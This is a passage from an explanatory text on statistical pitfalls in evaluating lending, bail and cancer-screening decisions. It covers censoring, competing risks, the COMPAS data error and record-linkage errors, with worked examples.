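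Comparing loans at the same age does not solve this problem. Nearly all these loans had the same 36 months in which to go bad (the last ones from 2021 had slightly less), but the vintages reached each age in different economic conditions.

Gradual changes are harder to explain than sudden ones. In the made-up table, each vintage may have been roughly a fifth to a quarter riskier than the one before because the lender was relaxing its standards. Or the borrowers may have been equally creditworthy while a worsening economy raised the risk of default by about that much every six months. Both explanations fit the figures about equally well, and a longer table would not distinguish them if the trend stayed steady. A loan's age is today's date minus its approval date, so age, current date and approval date can't vary independently.

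The lender needs information from outside the table. The OCC recommends a chronology log, a dated list of events such as new cut-off scores, marketing campaigns and changes in unemployment. If defaults rose only among loans granted after a new cut-off, the change in policy is the more likely cause. The lender can also compare borrowers who had the same credit score when they applied, which removes some of the effect of a changing mix of customers.

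An experiment gives a clearer answer. Banks already test new ways of managing accounts on part of a portfolio while keeping the old way for the rest. A lender could do the same with approvals, applying the old policy to a random half of applicants and the new policy to the other half. The two sets of loans would then be the same age and be exposed to the same economic conditions.

### Following the officers' overrides

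A lender that wants to know whether its loan officers improve on its model has to follow their decisions separately. In the OCC's handbook, a low-side override is an officer's approval of an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override is an officer's refusal of one who scored above it. Banks typically track the performance of overrides by the reason given, the score and the officer. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, as quoted by the EBA, has a similar rule for the risk grades that banks assign to borrowers. Banks must analyse how cases with overridden grades perform, including those that a particular person overrode.

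| Model | Officer | What the default curve reveals | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether loans that both accepted are sound | Whether the officer checked the case or just followed the model |
| Refuse | Approve | Whether the officer's exceptions repay | How similar applicants whom the officer also refused would have done |
| Approve | Refuse | Nothing, because there is no loan | Whether the officer prevented a default or lost a good customer |
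| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing, because there is no loan | Whether both were too strict |

Default curves are comparable only when they cover loans of the same age and vintage. If officers began making more exceptions six months ago, most of those loans are too new to have defaulted, and the officers will look better than the model for that reason alone.

The OCC suggests comparing low-side overrides (loans approved despite a score below the cut-off) with loans that only just passed. Officers should have a good reason for each exception, so the applicants they approve just below the cut-off should in theory do better than those just above it. In the OCC's illustrative figures, which imply a cut-off of 650, they do worse. Officers approved 60 applicants with scores of 625 to 649, and 8% of those loans went bad, compared with 5% of loans to applicants scoring 650 to 674.

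The difference between 8% and 5% is weak evidence because, with 60 loans, it means about five failures instead of three. Even if the 5% were known exactly, a bank would need about 480 overrides for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. The 100% bad rate in the lowest band proves almost nothing, because officers approved only two applicants there.

A higher default rate doesn't make the exceptions a mistake either. The lender in the earlier example gains 10 on each repaid loan and loses 100 on each default, so it makes money as long as fewer than one loan in 11, or about 9%, defaults. At an 8% default rate, the officers' exceptions would still be profitable, although less so than the loans that just passed.

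Even if the exceptions do well, lowering the cut-off could let in applicants who default far more often. In the OCC's example, the officers approved only 15% of applicants in the 625–649 band, and presumably chose the ones who looked safest. The FDIC warns more generally that overrides can seriously compromise tests of a model, and this kind of selection is one way that could happen.

High-side overrides leave no repayment record. In the OCC's example, officers refused 50 applicants who scored 650 to 674. If they would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with similar scores, the refusals prevented two or three defaults and turned away about 47 people who would have repaid. If the officers had spotted real warning signs, the refusals may have prevented many more defaults. For the lender in the earlier example, at least five of the 50 would have had to default for the refusals to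 pay off.

Lenders use reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The OCC considers data on refused applicants important for building models, because a model trained only on approved loans will underestimate the risk of lending to people like those the lender used to refuse. But lenders can't test the assumptions behind these estimates with their own records. Approving a random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse would provide real outcomes. The FDIC objects in its manual that lending to people just to improve a model would cost too much and could do harm.

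Differences between loan officers are a cheaper source of evidence, as differences between judges were in the bail research. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a high-cost UK lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random. Comparing the results of lenient and strict examiners helps show how profitable borderline applicants are. If borderline immigrant applicants bring in more profit than other borderline applicants, the examiners have been holding immigrants to a higher standard.

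Dobbie and colleagues found significant bias of this kind against immigrants and older people using the lender's preferred measure of long-run profit, but none using the short-run measure by which the lender judged its examiners. The examiners had an incentive to avoid applicants who were short of cash, even if lending to them would have been profitable in the long run. A rule based on machine-learning predictions of long-run profit could have raised profits and removed the bias. The method works only for applicants on whom examiners would disagree, so it can't estimate repayment among people every examiner would refuse.

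## Censoring and competing events in long follow-up

The formula that turns monthly hazards into a probability of default left out loans that borrowers repay early, which are often too common to ignore. *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025), a tutorial on forecasting loan losses, reports that about 19% of the repayment periods in its data ended in default and another 47% ended in an event that ruled default out, nearly always early settlement. Evaluators have to decide how to count such loans and how to handle people they can no longer follow.

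### Why an outcome may be missing

Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, separate the possible reasons:

| What happened | Example | Can the bad event still happen? |
|---|---|---|
| The study ended | A loan is ten months old when the lender counts defaults | Yes, and the lender may see it later |
| The evaluator lost contact | A woman moves abroad after a clear mammogram | Yes, but the evaluator won't see it |
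| A competing event came first | A borrower repays early, or a defendant dies | No |

The first two are censoring, because the event could still happen after observation stops, whereas a competing event makes it impossible. The records don't always show which occurred. A woman who develops cancer abroad looks healthy in her home country's registry, but she would also look healthy if the registry had failed to match her records.

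### Kaplan–Meier on six loans

Suppose a lender follows six loans for up to 24 months. It sells two of them to another company and can't see what happens afterwards.

| Loan | Last thing the lender saw | Month |
|---|---|---|
| A | Default | 6 |
| B | Sold, no default so far | 9 |
| C | Default | 12 |
| D | Sold, no default so far | 15 |
| E | Default | 18 |
| F | No default | 24 |

If the lender counts B and D as good loans, the default rate is 3 out of 6, or 50%. If it leaves them out, the rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Counting them as good assumes that neither defaulted after the sale, while leaving them out discards the months in which the lender could see that they had not defaulted.

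The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses those months. Let nᵢ be the number of loans still under observation just before a default, and dᵢ the number that default at that moment. The chance of getting to time t without a default is the product, over all the defaults so far, of the shares that survived each one:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

| Month | Loans under observation | Defaults | Share that survive | Chance of no default so far |
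|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83.3% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 62.5% |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 31.3% |

The estimated default rate at 24 months is therefore 68.8%. In effect, each loan starts with a weight of one sixth, and when B disappears, its weight is split equally among the four remaining loans. This is reasonable if the lender sold B for reasons unrelated to its risk, so that B would have done about as well as the others.

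### When a borrower repays early

Now suppose the borrowers repaid B and D in full in months 9 and 15. The counts in the table stay the same, so Kaplan–Meier still gives 68.8%. But the lender knows the outcome of all six loans, and three defaulted, so the rate is 50%. Kaplan–Meier overestimates the rate because it shifts the weight of the repaid loans to loans that can still default.

Cumulative incidence avoids this error. It is the probability that the event happens by a given time, allowing for competing events:

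F(t) = Σ S(tᵢ₋₁) × dᵢ/nᵢ

Here S is the chance that a loan has neither defaulted nor been repaid by the previous event. For the six loans, the sum is 1 × 1/6 + 4/6 × 1/4 + 2/6 × 1/2 = 50%. This method, the Aalen–Johansen estimator, also handles real censoring, such as when a loan is sold.

The difference can be large in a realistic portfolio. Suppose open loans default at a constant rate of 1% a month and borrowers repay early at a constant 3% a month. After 24 months, the two methods give:

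- Early repayment treated as censoring: 1 − e^(−0.01 × 24) = 21.3%
- Cumulative incidence: 0.01/0.04 × (1 − e^(−0.04 × 24)) = 15.4%

By then 61.7% of the loans have ended, a quarter of them in default. Out of 1,000 loans, 154 have defaulted, borrowers have repaid 463 early and 383 are still open. A lender that relied on the 21.3% figure would expect 59 more defaults than occurred. That figure estimates how many loans would default if nobody could repay early, provided that the early repayers would otherwise have been as risky as everyone else.

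da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, measured the error on real loans from Bondora, an online platform where individuals lend to each other. Treating early repayment as censoring gave a 12-month default rate of 22.2%, compared with a correct 20.0%. The gap was only 0.2 percentage points for the safest credit rating but 3.9 points for the riskiest, so the wrong method also exaggerated the difference between safe and risky borrowers.

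The size of the error depends on when competing events happen as well as how many there are. Espuny-Pujol (2026), in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, gives an example of 100 patients followed for six years, of whom 30 relapse and 40 die without relapsing. If all the deaths come first, only 60 patients are left when the relapses begin, and Kaplan–Meier gives a relapse rate of 30 out of 60, or 50%, whereas it gives the correct 30% if all the relapses come first. Similarly, borrowers who refinance within months of taking out a loan distort the estimated default rate more than those who repay just before the end.

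Long follow-up leaves more time for competing events. Espuny-Pujol also analysed 241 patients with a blood disorder that can turn into cancer. After 25 years, 24.1% had developed the cancer and 60.2% had died without it. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the cancer risk, which treats those deaths as censored, was 38.6%.

### Why the error differs between groups

Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, prove a simple rule for the size of the error. Let F_wrong be the probability of default if early repayment were impossible, which is what an evaluator reports after treating repayment as censoring. Let F_right be the cumulative incidence. Then

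(F_wrong − F_right) / F_wrong = P(a competing event came first | default would have happened by time t)

In the loan example, the left side is (21.3 − 15.4) / 21.3 = 27.7%. So of the loans that would have defaulted within 24 months if early repayment were impossible, borrowers repay 27.7% before they default. The overstatement is 38% of the correct figure. Nobody can check this loan by loan, because nobody can observe when a repaid loan would have defaulted. The Kaplan–Meier estimate also matches F_wrong only if early repayers are otherwise as risky as other borrowers, but it is never lower than the cumulative incidence, even if their risk differs.

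The rule implies that the error is larger for groups with more competing events. Suppose two loan officers approve borrowers who default at the same rate, 1% a month, but the first officer's borrowers repay early at 3% a month and the second's at 1%.

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Default by 24 months, repayment treated as censoring | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Default by 24 months, cumulative incidence | 15.4% | 19.1% |
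| Relative overstatement | 27.7% | 10.7% |

Jeanselme and colleagues tested the idea on 4,434 people in the Framingham Heart Study, where death from other causes competes with cardiovascular disease. Among participants aged 50 or over, 25.6% died of other causes, compared with 11.0% of younger ones. Allowing for those deaths improved predictions more for the older group, as the theory implies, though by ten years the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. When they applied a US guideline that recommends statins to people over 40 with a ten-year risk of at least 10%, the corrected model spared 1.8% of people unnecessary treatment but missed an extra 0.2% who needed it. In simulations, more flexible models removed the error only if they allowed for competing events.

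The correct figures can also mislead. The first officer has fewer defaults only because the borrowers leave sooner, and they are no safer while they owe money. Sierra and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary cancer drug that does nothing against cancer but causes fatal heart disease. Fewer patients would die of cancer because more would die of heart disease first. An evaluator should therefore report competing events alongside the outcome of interest, as well as the monthly default rate among loans still open.

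### ProPublica's two-year file

The most widely used data on criminal risk scores contain a simpler mistake in handling censoring. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score sold by Northpointe, and reported that its errors differed between Black and white defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, and counted new arrests within two years.

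ProPublica's COMPAS records end on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of records. ProPublica says it removed people with less than two years of information, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the file still included anyone who had reoffended, however recently they were scored. For example, if two people were scored on 1 October 2014 and followed for 18 months, and police arrested only one of them for a new offence, only that person stayed in the file.

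The rule added 998 late entrants, all reoffenders. The file had 7,214 people, of whom 3,251 (45.1%) had reoffended within two years. Removing the late entrants leaves 6,216 people and 2,253 reoffenders (36.2%).

The table shows how the mistake affected the usual measures of the score. "High" here combines COMPAS's medium and high categories, as ProPublica did.

| Measure | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
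|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate: non-reoffenders rated high | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate: reoffenders rated low | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| People rated high who reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| People rated low who did not reoffend | 69% | 76% |
| Predictions that were correct | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the mistake added none of them, so the rate could not change. The false negative rate depends only on reoffenders. It could have changed a great deal, but COMPAS had rated 62% of the late entrants high, almost the same as the 63% of earlier reoffenders. This similarity was partly luck, because the late entrants had all reoffended within 15 to 24 months, and more of them would have had high scores if COMPAS were better at spotting people who reoffend quickly. The next two rows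 of the table mix reoffenders with non-reoffenders, so adding 998 reoffenders raised one and lowered the other.

The correction doesn't change ProPublica's best-known finding. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high in both versions of the file. Northpointe had defended the score with the other kind of measure, the share of people in each risk category who went on to reoffend. For defendants rated high, the correction lowers that share from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The gap between the groups grows from about four percentage points to six, which slightly weakens Northpointe's case. Northpointe also missed the mistake and used the same file in its reply.

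The Kaplan–Meier method would have made the two-year cut unnecessary. It keeps late entrants in the analysis, whether or not they reoffend, and counts them only until their records end. ProPublica used it elsewhere in the same investigation, on more than 10,000 defendants. Barenstein applied it to the full data and found that 34% had reoffended within two years.

Researchers kept using the faulty file. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists the problem among the flaws of the COMPAS data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) still used the two-year file to compare how researchers process the data, but its argument concerned the racial categories they keep, which the mistake affects much less.

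### Time in custody

Even the corrected rate of 36.2% may be slightly too high. ProPublica wanted two years at liberty, so it left out non-reoffenders who had spent too much of the period in jail or prison, but it kept reoffenders regardless of their time in custody. Barenstein's figures suggest that this removed roughly one in ten non-reoffenders from the 2013 cases. Restoring them would lower the rate to about 34%, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Barenstein attributes the difference between the corrected rate and the Kaplan–Meier estimate to the late entrants, who are in the full data but not in the corrected file. Both explanations may be partly right.

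Days in custody shouldn't count as time at risk. Custody is usually temporary, unlike death or early repayment, so the evaluator can stop counting when a person enters custody and resume when they are released.

If follow-up time includes time in custody, a judge who detains more people will look safer. Suppose police arrest 2% of free defendants each month, and two judges each handle 1,000 cases. Judge A's defendants each spend the first month of the next year in custody, and judge B's spend the first four.

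| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants rearrested within the year | 197 | 148 |
| Total months at liberty before a rearrest or the end of the year | about 9,870 | about 7,390 |
| Rearrests per 100 months at liberty | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Judge B's defendants had a quarter fewer rearrests, although they were just as risky when free. The 148 is a fair count of people rearrested that year, since the extra detention did prevent or postpone some arrests, but it is not evidence that judge B was better at identifying dangerous defendants. The monthly rate corrects for time spent free, but people detained all year contribute no months to it, so the problem of selective labels remains.

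Ferrante, Loh and Maller (2010), in *Assessing the impact of 'available street time' and mortality*, measured the effect of custody and death on rearrest estimates in Western Australia. They linked arrest records to prison, police lock-up and death records, and estimated the chance of a new arrest within two years of the last one. Among 17,337 people who had ever been in prison, excluding time in custody and time after death raised the estimate from 78% to 80% for non-Indigenous men and from 90% to 92% for Indigenous men. The largest change was from 66% to 71%, for non-Indigenous men arrested for violence.

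The correction mattered more over short periods. At six months, the uncorrected figures were 7.6% too low for Indigenous men and 12.5% too low for those arrested for violence. Beyond two years, Ferrante and colleagues found no significant difference for any group. They conclude that the usual methods are good enough for the offender population as a whole. This conclusion is less reassuring for comparisons between judges, because judges may differ far more in their use of custody than these averages suggest, and their bail decisions often last only months. Ferrante and colleagues also cite an evaluation of a Queensland drug court in which allowing for custody raised the estimated rate of offending by 50%.

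The method ends follow-up at death, which treats death as censoring. Only about 5% of the former prisoners died during a study that covered two decades, so this can't have changed the two-year figures much. It could matter in a 20-year study of older people.

### People who disappear for a reason

Kaplan–Meier assumes that people who drop out face the same future risk as those who stay. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this random censoring in *Position* and distinguish it from two other assumptions. Under independent censoring, dropping out is related to risk, but only through characteristics that the evaluator has recorded. In a cancer study, for example, patients with more advanced tumours might be more likely both to die and to leave. Under dependent censoring, also called informative censoring, dropping out is related to risk even among people with the same recorded characteristics.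 This happens if a lender sells loans when its staff hear of a borrower's troubles but doesn't note those troubles in the file.

The data generally can't show which assumption is true, because checking would require the outcomes that nobody saw. Barenstein, for instance, could not tell what had happened to defendants who left Florida or died. They may count as people who did not reoffend.

The easiest check is to use a cohort of equal age, which includes only people who entered early enough for the full follow-up, whatever happened to them. The Wisconsin Department of Justice requires the same length of follow-up for everyone in a reoffending study, and lenders' vintage tables compare loans at the same age for a similar reason. Using such a cohort would have prevented ProPublica's mistake. But it excludes the newest cases and doesn't correct for people who are lost to follow-up partway through.

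Weighting can help with those people if the evaluator knows enough about them. Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants, half with a stable address and half without, and the evaluator can trace only 750 of them after two years:

| | Released | Traced | Rearrested among those traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable address | 500 | 450 (90%) | 90 (20%) |
| No stable address | 500 | 300 (60%) | 120 (40%) |

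The rearrest rate among those traced is 210 out of 750, or 28%. This is too low if the missing people resemble the traced people with the same kind of address, because most of the missing had no stable address and that group had a higher rearrest rate. To correct this, the evaluator divides the number of rearrests in each address group by the share of that group traced. That gives 90/0.9 + 120/0.6 = 300 rearrests, or 30%.

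Weighting fails if the people who vanished were riskier than others with the same kind of address, perhaps because some were avoiding the police. The evaluator can then calculate bounds on the rearrest rate, which is 21% if none of the missing 250 were rearrested and 46% if all were. Intermediate assumptions are usually more informative. If the missing were one and a half times as likely to be rearrested as traced people with the same kind of address, the rate would be 34.5%, and if twice as likely, 39%. Da Silva and Alvares used a more formal version of this approach on hard-drive failure data, varying the assumed link between censoring and risk because no test could reveal it.

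Bounds are most useful for comparing reviewers. If another judge's defendants had a rearrest rate of 50% with nobody missing, this judge's rate would be lower whatever happened to the 250 people nobody could trace. If the other judge's rate were 35%, which judge had the lower rate would depend on those 250 people, and the evaluator would do better to look for them than to refine the weights.

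## Errors and barriers in linking decisions to registries

Some people whom an evaluator can't trace are in the registry under a new surname or a mistyped birth date. This kind of error, a missed match, can make a woman with cancer look healthy. Linkage can also produce a false match, which joins two people's records, so that a healthy woman appears to have cancer. Either error changes the measured performance of the algorithm and the reviewer, although it has nothing to do with what they decided.

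### Matching on an identifier

Exact matching joins two records only if certain details are identical, ideally including a number unique to one person. In *Development and quality appraisal of a new English breast screening linked data*, Brettschneider, Morrison and colleagues (2024) joined screening records to the cancer registry and death records using the NHS number, which identifies a patient throughout England's health service. They combined 83 data sets, 79 of them from separate screening centres. The number became universal only in 1997, and outcomes before then are incomplete because many links failed.

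After a registry record is matched to the right woman, her cancer must still be linked to a particular decision. The registry had no reliable record of which cancers screening had found, so Brettschneider and colleagues relied on dates. They linked a registered cancer to a screen that had found cancer if the diagnosis came between 7 days before the screen and 100 days after it. Under this rule, a cancer that screening found but that took 15 weeks to diagnose would be classed as one that screening had not found. They also had no way to link a film reader's work across centres, so nobody could use the data to follow a reader who moved.

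When the number is missing or wrong, exact matching has to fall back on other details. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, tested the rules that England then used to link hospital records. Sex and birth date had to agree, along with one of the following:

1. the NHS number
2. the hospital's own patient number and the postcode
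3. the postcode alone, unless the NHS numbers differed

These rules were applied to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care, where a specialist registry had already identified which admissions belonged to the same child. The rules missed 4.1% of the true matches and produced false matches for 0.2% of the records that had no true match. As a result, the calculated readmission rate was 3.8% too low.

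Matching is even harder without a stable identification number. *Estimation of Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality in Japan* describes identifiers that change when a person moves or their marital status changes, which happened to an estimated 20% of people within five years.

### Weighing the evidence for one pair

Probabilistic matching allows some details to differ and estimates how likely it is that two records belong to the same person. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free linkage software from the UK's Ministry of Justice, explains the standard method. For each detail, let m be the probability of what the evaluator sees if the records belong to the same person, and u the probability if they belong to different people. The weight of the evidence is

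weight = log₂(m/u)

A weight of +1 doubles the odds of a match, and a weight of −1 halves them. The evaluator adds the weights to a starting weight, which reflects how likely any two records are to match before anyone compares them.

Suppose a screening programme has a record for Helen Marsh, and the cancer registry has one for Helen Doyle with the same birth date and postcode. The registry holds 100,000 records, and about 1% of screened women are in it, so the chance that a randomly chosen pair of records, one from each source, belongs to the same woman is about 1 in 10 million.

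| Evidence | Same woman (m) | Different women (u) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before comparing details | | | −23.3 |
| First name agrees | 97.6% | 0.5% | +7.6 |
| Surname differs | 6.8% | 99.9% | −3.9 |
| Birth date agrees | 99.5% | 0.01% | +13.3 |
| Postcode agrees | 69% | 0.005% | +13.8 |
| Total | | | +7.5 |

The m values come from *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors*, which compared the details of about 127,000 people who appeared in two NHS databases in Cambridgeshire. The u values are illustrative. A total of 7.5 means odds of about 180 to 1, or a 99.5% probability that the two Helens are the same woman.

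If she had moved house but kept her surname, the total would be 5.8 and the probability 98%. If she had also changed her surname, the total would fall to about −8 and the probability to 0.4%, so the software would not link her records. People often do both at once when they marry or divorce. The model assumes that the details vary independently, so it counts one life event as two separate pieces of evidence against a match.

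The evaluator must also choose the probability above which two records count as linked. The Cambridgeshire researchers tried different thresholds on four databases, using NHS numbers to check the results:

| Threshold | People in both databases for whom the software declared a match | Declared matches with the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98.0% | 0.97% |
| Default | 96.5% | 0.25% |
| Strict | 73.5% | 0.08% |

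The best threshold for accepting a link depends on the research question. The Ministry of Justice therefore provides its linked data on courts, prisons and probation with links at three levels of confidence (*MoJ: Data First (Splink)*, 2024). Researchers can run the same analysis at each level to see whether the result changes.

### Twenty false links in 100,000 women

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women. Radiologists find 300 cancers and another 100 appear as interval cancers, so the true sensitivity is 300 / 400, or 75%. The programme already has records of the 300, so it needs the registry only to find the other 100.

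| Quality of the links | Interval cancers counted | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 75.0% |
| 10% of true links missed | 90 | 76.9% |
| 1 in 5,000 women falsely linked | 120 | 71.4% |
| Both errors | 110 | 73.2% |

The false links do more damage, although they affect only 0.02% of the women, because about 1,000 women have no interval cancer for every woman who has one. One in six of the 120 recorded interval cancers would belong to someone else. A review panel might notice the error when comparing the old mammogram with the images taken at diagnosis, but counting registry entries alone would not reveal it.

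Linkage errors can cancel out, so a plausible total does not prove that the linkage is good. With one false link per 10,000 women and 10% of true links missed, the sensitivity would be exactly right, but ten of the women counted would have been linked by mistake.

Comparisons between two groups work differently. Suppose a trial has 100,000 women in each group, and AI support reduces interval cancers from 100 to 80.

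| Quality of the links | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 10% of true links missed | 90 | 72 | 18 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 5,000 women falsely linked | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0.83 |

Missed matches shrink the difference between groups but do not change the ratio, while false matches pull the ratio towards 1. In a trial like MASAI, which tested whether AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, false matches would make it easier for a worse method to pass. If the true counts were 125 and 100 interval cancers, a ratio of 1.25, 20 false matches in each group would lower the measured ratio to 1.21.

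*The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Bodawatte Gedara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found a similar pattern. False matches reduced the estimated effects, and missed matches made the estimates less precise. Eleven of the 13 reported that linkage errors had considerably affected the findings, although researchers may be more likely to publish on linkage errors when the errors matter.

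### Trials that miss real effects

Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues (2020), in *Dude, Where's My Treatment Effect?*, worked out what linkage errors do to criminal justice experiments. In such a trial, researchers typically search arrest records for each participant and count anyone they don't find as not arrested. If a is the share of arrested people whose records the search misses, and f is the share of the others whom it wrongly links to an arrest, then

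estimated effect = (1 − a − f) × true effect

The formula assumes that the errors are equally common in both groups. A smaller estimated effect is also harder to distinguish from chance. Tahamont and colleagues give the example of a trial with 500 people in which half of the control group is arrested and the programme cuts arrests by a quarter. With perfect links, the trial has a 20% chance of missing the effect. That chance rises to about 28% when a and f add up to 10%, and to 39% when they add up to 20%. Bringing it back down from 39% to 20% would take about 750 people.

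Accepting only exact matches can miss true ones, though many researchers do it because it seems cautious. Tahamont and colleagues tested exact matching on Oregon court records, in which a unique number identified the true matches. When 20% of the true matches contained a discrepancy, exact matching missed all of those. A machine-learning method trained on known matches missed only 7.4% and wrongly linked 0.2% of the people who had no true match.

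That tradeoff is worthwhile when half the participants are arrested, but in the screening example, false links for 0.2% of women would add about 200 spurious interval cancers to the 100 real ones. Evaluators need much stricter linkage to measure a rare outcome than to compare arrest rates.

Tahamont and colleagues also explain why the share of records that link doesn't measure the quality of the linkage when the link itself is the outcome. A low rate is a warning when a researcher links pupils to a school register, because nearly all of them should match. But when a researcher links people to arrest records, a low rate could mean either that few were arrested or that the search missed many who were. A null result, such as those of the Dane County and Utah bail trials, is therefore easier to trust if the researchers also report how well their search worked.

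### When some people are harder to match

In the Cambridgeshire data, surnames differed between the two databases for 6.8% of women and 2.2% of men. Women were also less likely to be matched correctly, and most of the failures involved completely different surnames. If arrest records had the same pattern, a court would miss more of the women's rearrests, and releasing women would look safer than it was.

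Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that the odds of a missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black children as for white children, and 1.35 times as high for Asian children. Suppose linkage in a screening study had a similar gap between Black and white women, missing 4% of interval cancers in white women and 13% in Black women. If the true sensitivity were 75% in both groups, it would appear to be 75.8% for white women and 77.5% for Black women, so the programme would seem to work better for Black women because more of their interval cancers were missed in linkage. False matches, which were also more common among Black children, would have the opposite effect.

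The direction of the gap varies by place. *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome*, which linked mental health records in south London to hospital and death records, found that patients from every other ethnic group it examined were less likely to match than white patients. In Cambridgeshire, Black patients and those of mixed ethnicity were more likely than white patients to be matched correctly. Evaluators therefore have to measure the gap in their own data. Changing the linkage method can also reduce the gap. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* reports that adding a probabilistic step to the English hospital rules reduced missed matches and made estimated readmission rates less biased for ethnic minorities.

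Even in a randomised trial, links can be better in one group than in the other, because the treatment can affect the records. In the Australian trial that Price, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Evaluating the "right@home" randomised trial of nurse home visiting*, nurses regularly visited one group of mothers for two years. The researchers later obtained linked school records for 58.4% of the visited group's children and 48.5% of the control group's. They think the extra contact with the visited families explains the gap.

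A screening algorithm that recalls more women could have a similar effect, since a clinic may update a woman's name and address when she comes back. Suppose each group in a trial has 100 interval cancers, and the registry search misses 5% of them in the AI group and 15% in the control group. The counts would be 95 and 85, so AI would seem to raise interval cancers by 12%.

Even a small imbalance in missed matches between groups can change a trial's conclusion when the result is close. In MASAI, the upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18 and the limit was 1.20. If the search had missed two interval cancers in the AI group and none in the control group, the correct upper end would have been about 1.21, and the trial would have failed its main test. There is no sign that this happened, and Scandinavian countries often identify each person by the same number in all their registers, which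 makes missed matches less likely.

### A national total and a placebo test

Kelly and colleagues, who tested Google's software on old British mammograms, found that the screening services' own databases could be missing interval cancers. A service does not automatically learn of a cancer that another hospital diagnoses. According to *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, it usually finds out through SHIM, a national system for screening histories.

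Kelly and colleagues obtained each service's interval cancer rate from SHIM. They then added randomly chosen known interval cancers to each sample until it reached that rate, taking some from as early as 2011 or as late as 2018 where necessary. With these cancers included, the sensitivity of the services' own screening was 72%. If a fifth of the interval cancers had been missing, the sensitivity would have appeared to be 77%.

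This correction fixes the number of interval cancers but not necessarily the mix, because the added cancers are ones that somebody had already traced. If the untraced cancers were different, perhaps because the women had moved away or gone to a private clinic, the estimate of the software's sensitivity could still be slightly wrong. The national figures may also be incomplete. For 39 of 721 later cancers (5.4%), the researchers could not mark where the tumour was because records were missing, so they could not check whether the AI had flagged the right spot.

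Researchers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tested their links in another way. The county uses an algorithm to score children reported as possibly abused or neglected. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, by Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, used probabilistic matching to link the records of 47,305 such children to those of a Pittsburgh children's hospital. The hospital had treated 14.5 per 1,000 children in the highest-risk 5% for injuries, compared with 4.9 per 1,000 in the lower-risk half. For injuries from abuse, the rates were 2.0 and 0.2 per 1,000.

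Better matching could have produced part of this gap if the agency held fuller details on high-risk children. Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore checked whether the risk score was associated with cancer, which it should not predict, and found no association. If high-risk children had been easier to match, their recorded cancer rate should also have been higher. Childhood cancer is rare, though, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in matching.

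The link also covered only one hospital, whereas Grimon and Mills had records from hospitals across Colorado. AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020), a news release from the university of two of the researchers, describes the link as a one-off. The link is good evidence about the algorithm's predictions, but it can't show whether staff made better decisions with them, because the hospital records ended in 2015 and the county began using the tool in 2016.

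### Permission, delay and the vendor's files

Evaluators first need a legal basis for using the records. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently alongside routine screening, they needed approval from an ethics committee, the screening programme's research advisers and a national group on patient confidentiality. The last approval, under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, allowed them to include women unless they opted out. Only 43 women opted out, in a study of nearly 11,000 cases.

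Asking everyone for consent loses more people. In the Australian trial, more than 80% of parents agreed to the linkage, but the researchers received linked records for only 57% of the children in Tasmania and 52% in Victoria. Some children had changed schools or never had the assessment, and others had a name or birth date that did not match. The education departments did not record how many fell into each group, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from poor matching.

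Opt-outs can also make outcomes look better than they were. Brettschneider and colleagues report that 5.3% of people had used England's national opt-out, which did not apply to the study's screening data because no confidential information left the public health agency. The cancer registry has a separate opt-out. If a woman uses only the registry opt-out, her screening record stays in the data but her cancer disappears from the registry, so an all-clear from screening looks correct.

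Each additional data owner adds work. Brettschneider and colleagues collected data from the screening centres between November 2018 and May 2019, but could not get any from three centres because of software problems. They used a version of the cancer registry from August 2021 and published in December 2023, five years and eight months after the last screens in the data. They do not report how much of that time they spent getting permissions. Linking records once for many users can save some of the work. The Ministry of Justice had supported about 40 projects with its linked data by December 2024, but each researcher still needs accreditation, and the data owners' representatives still examine each proposal.

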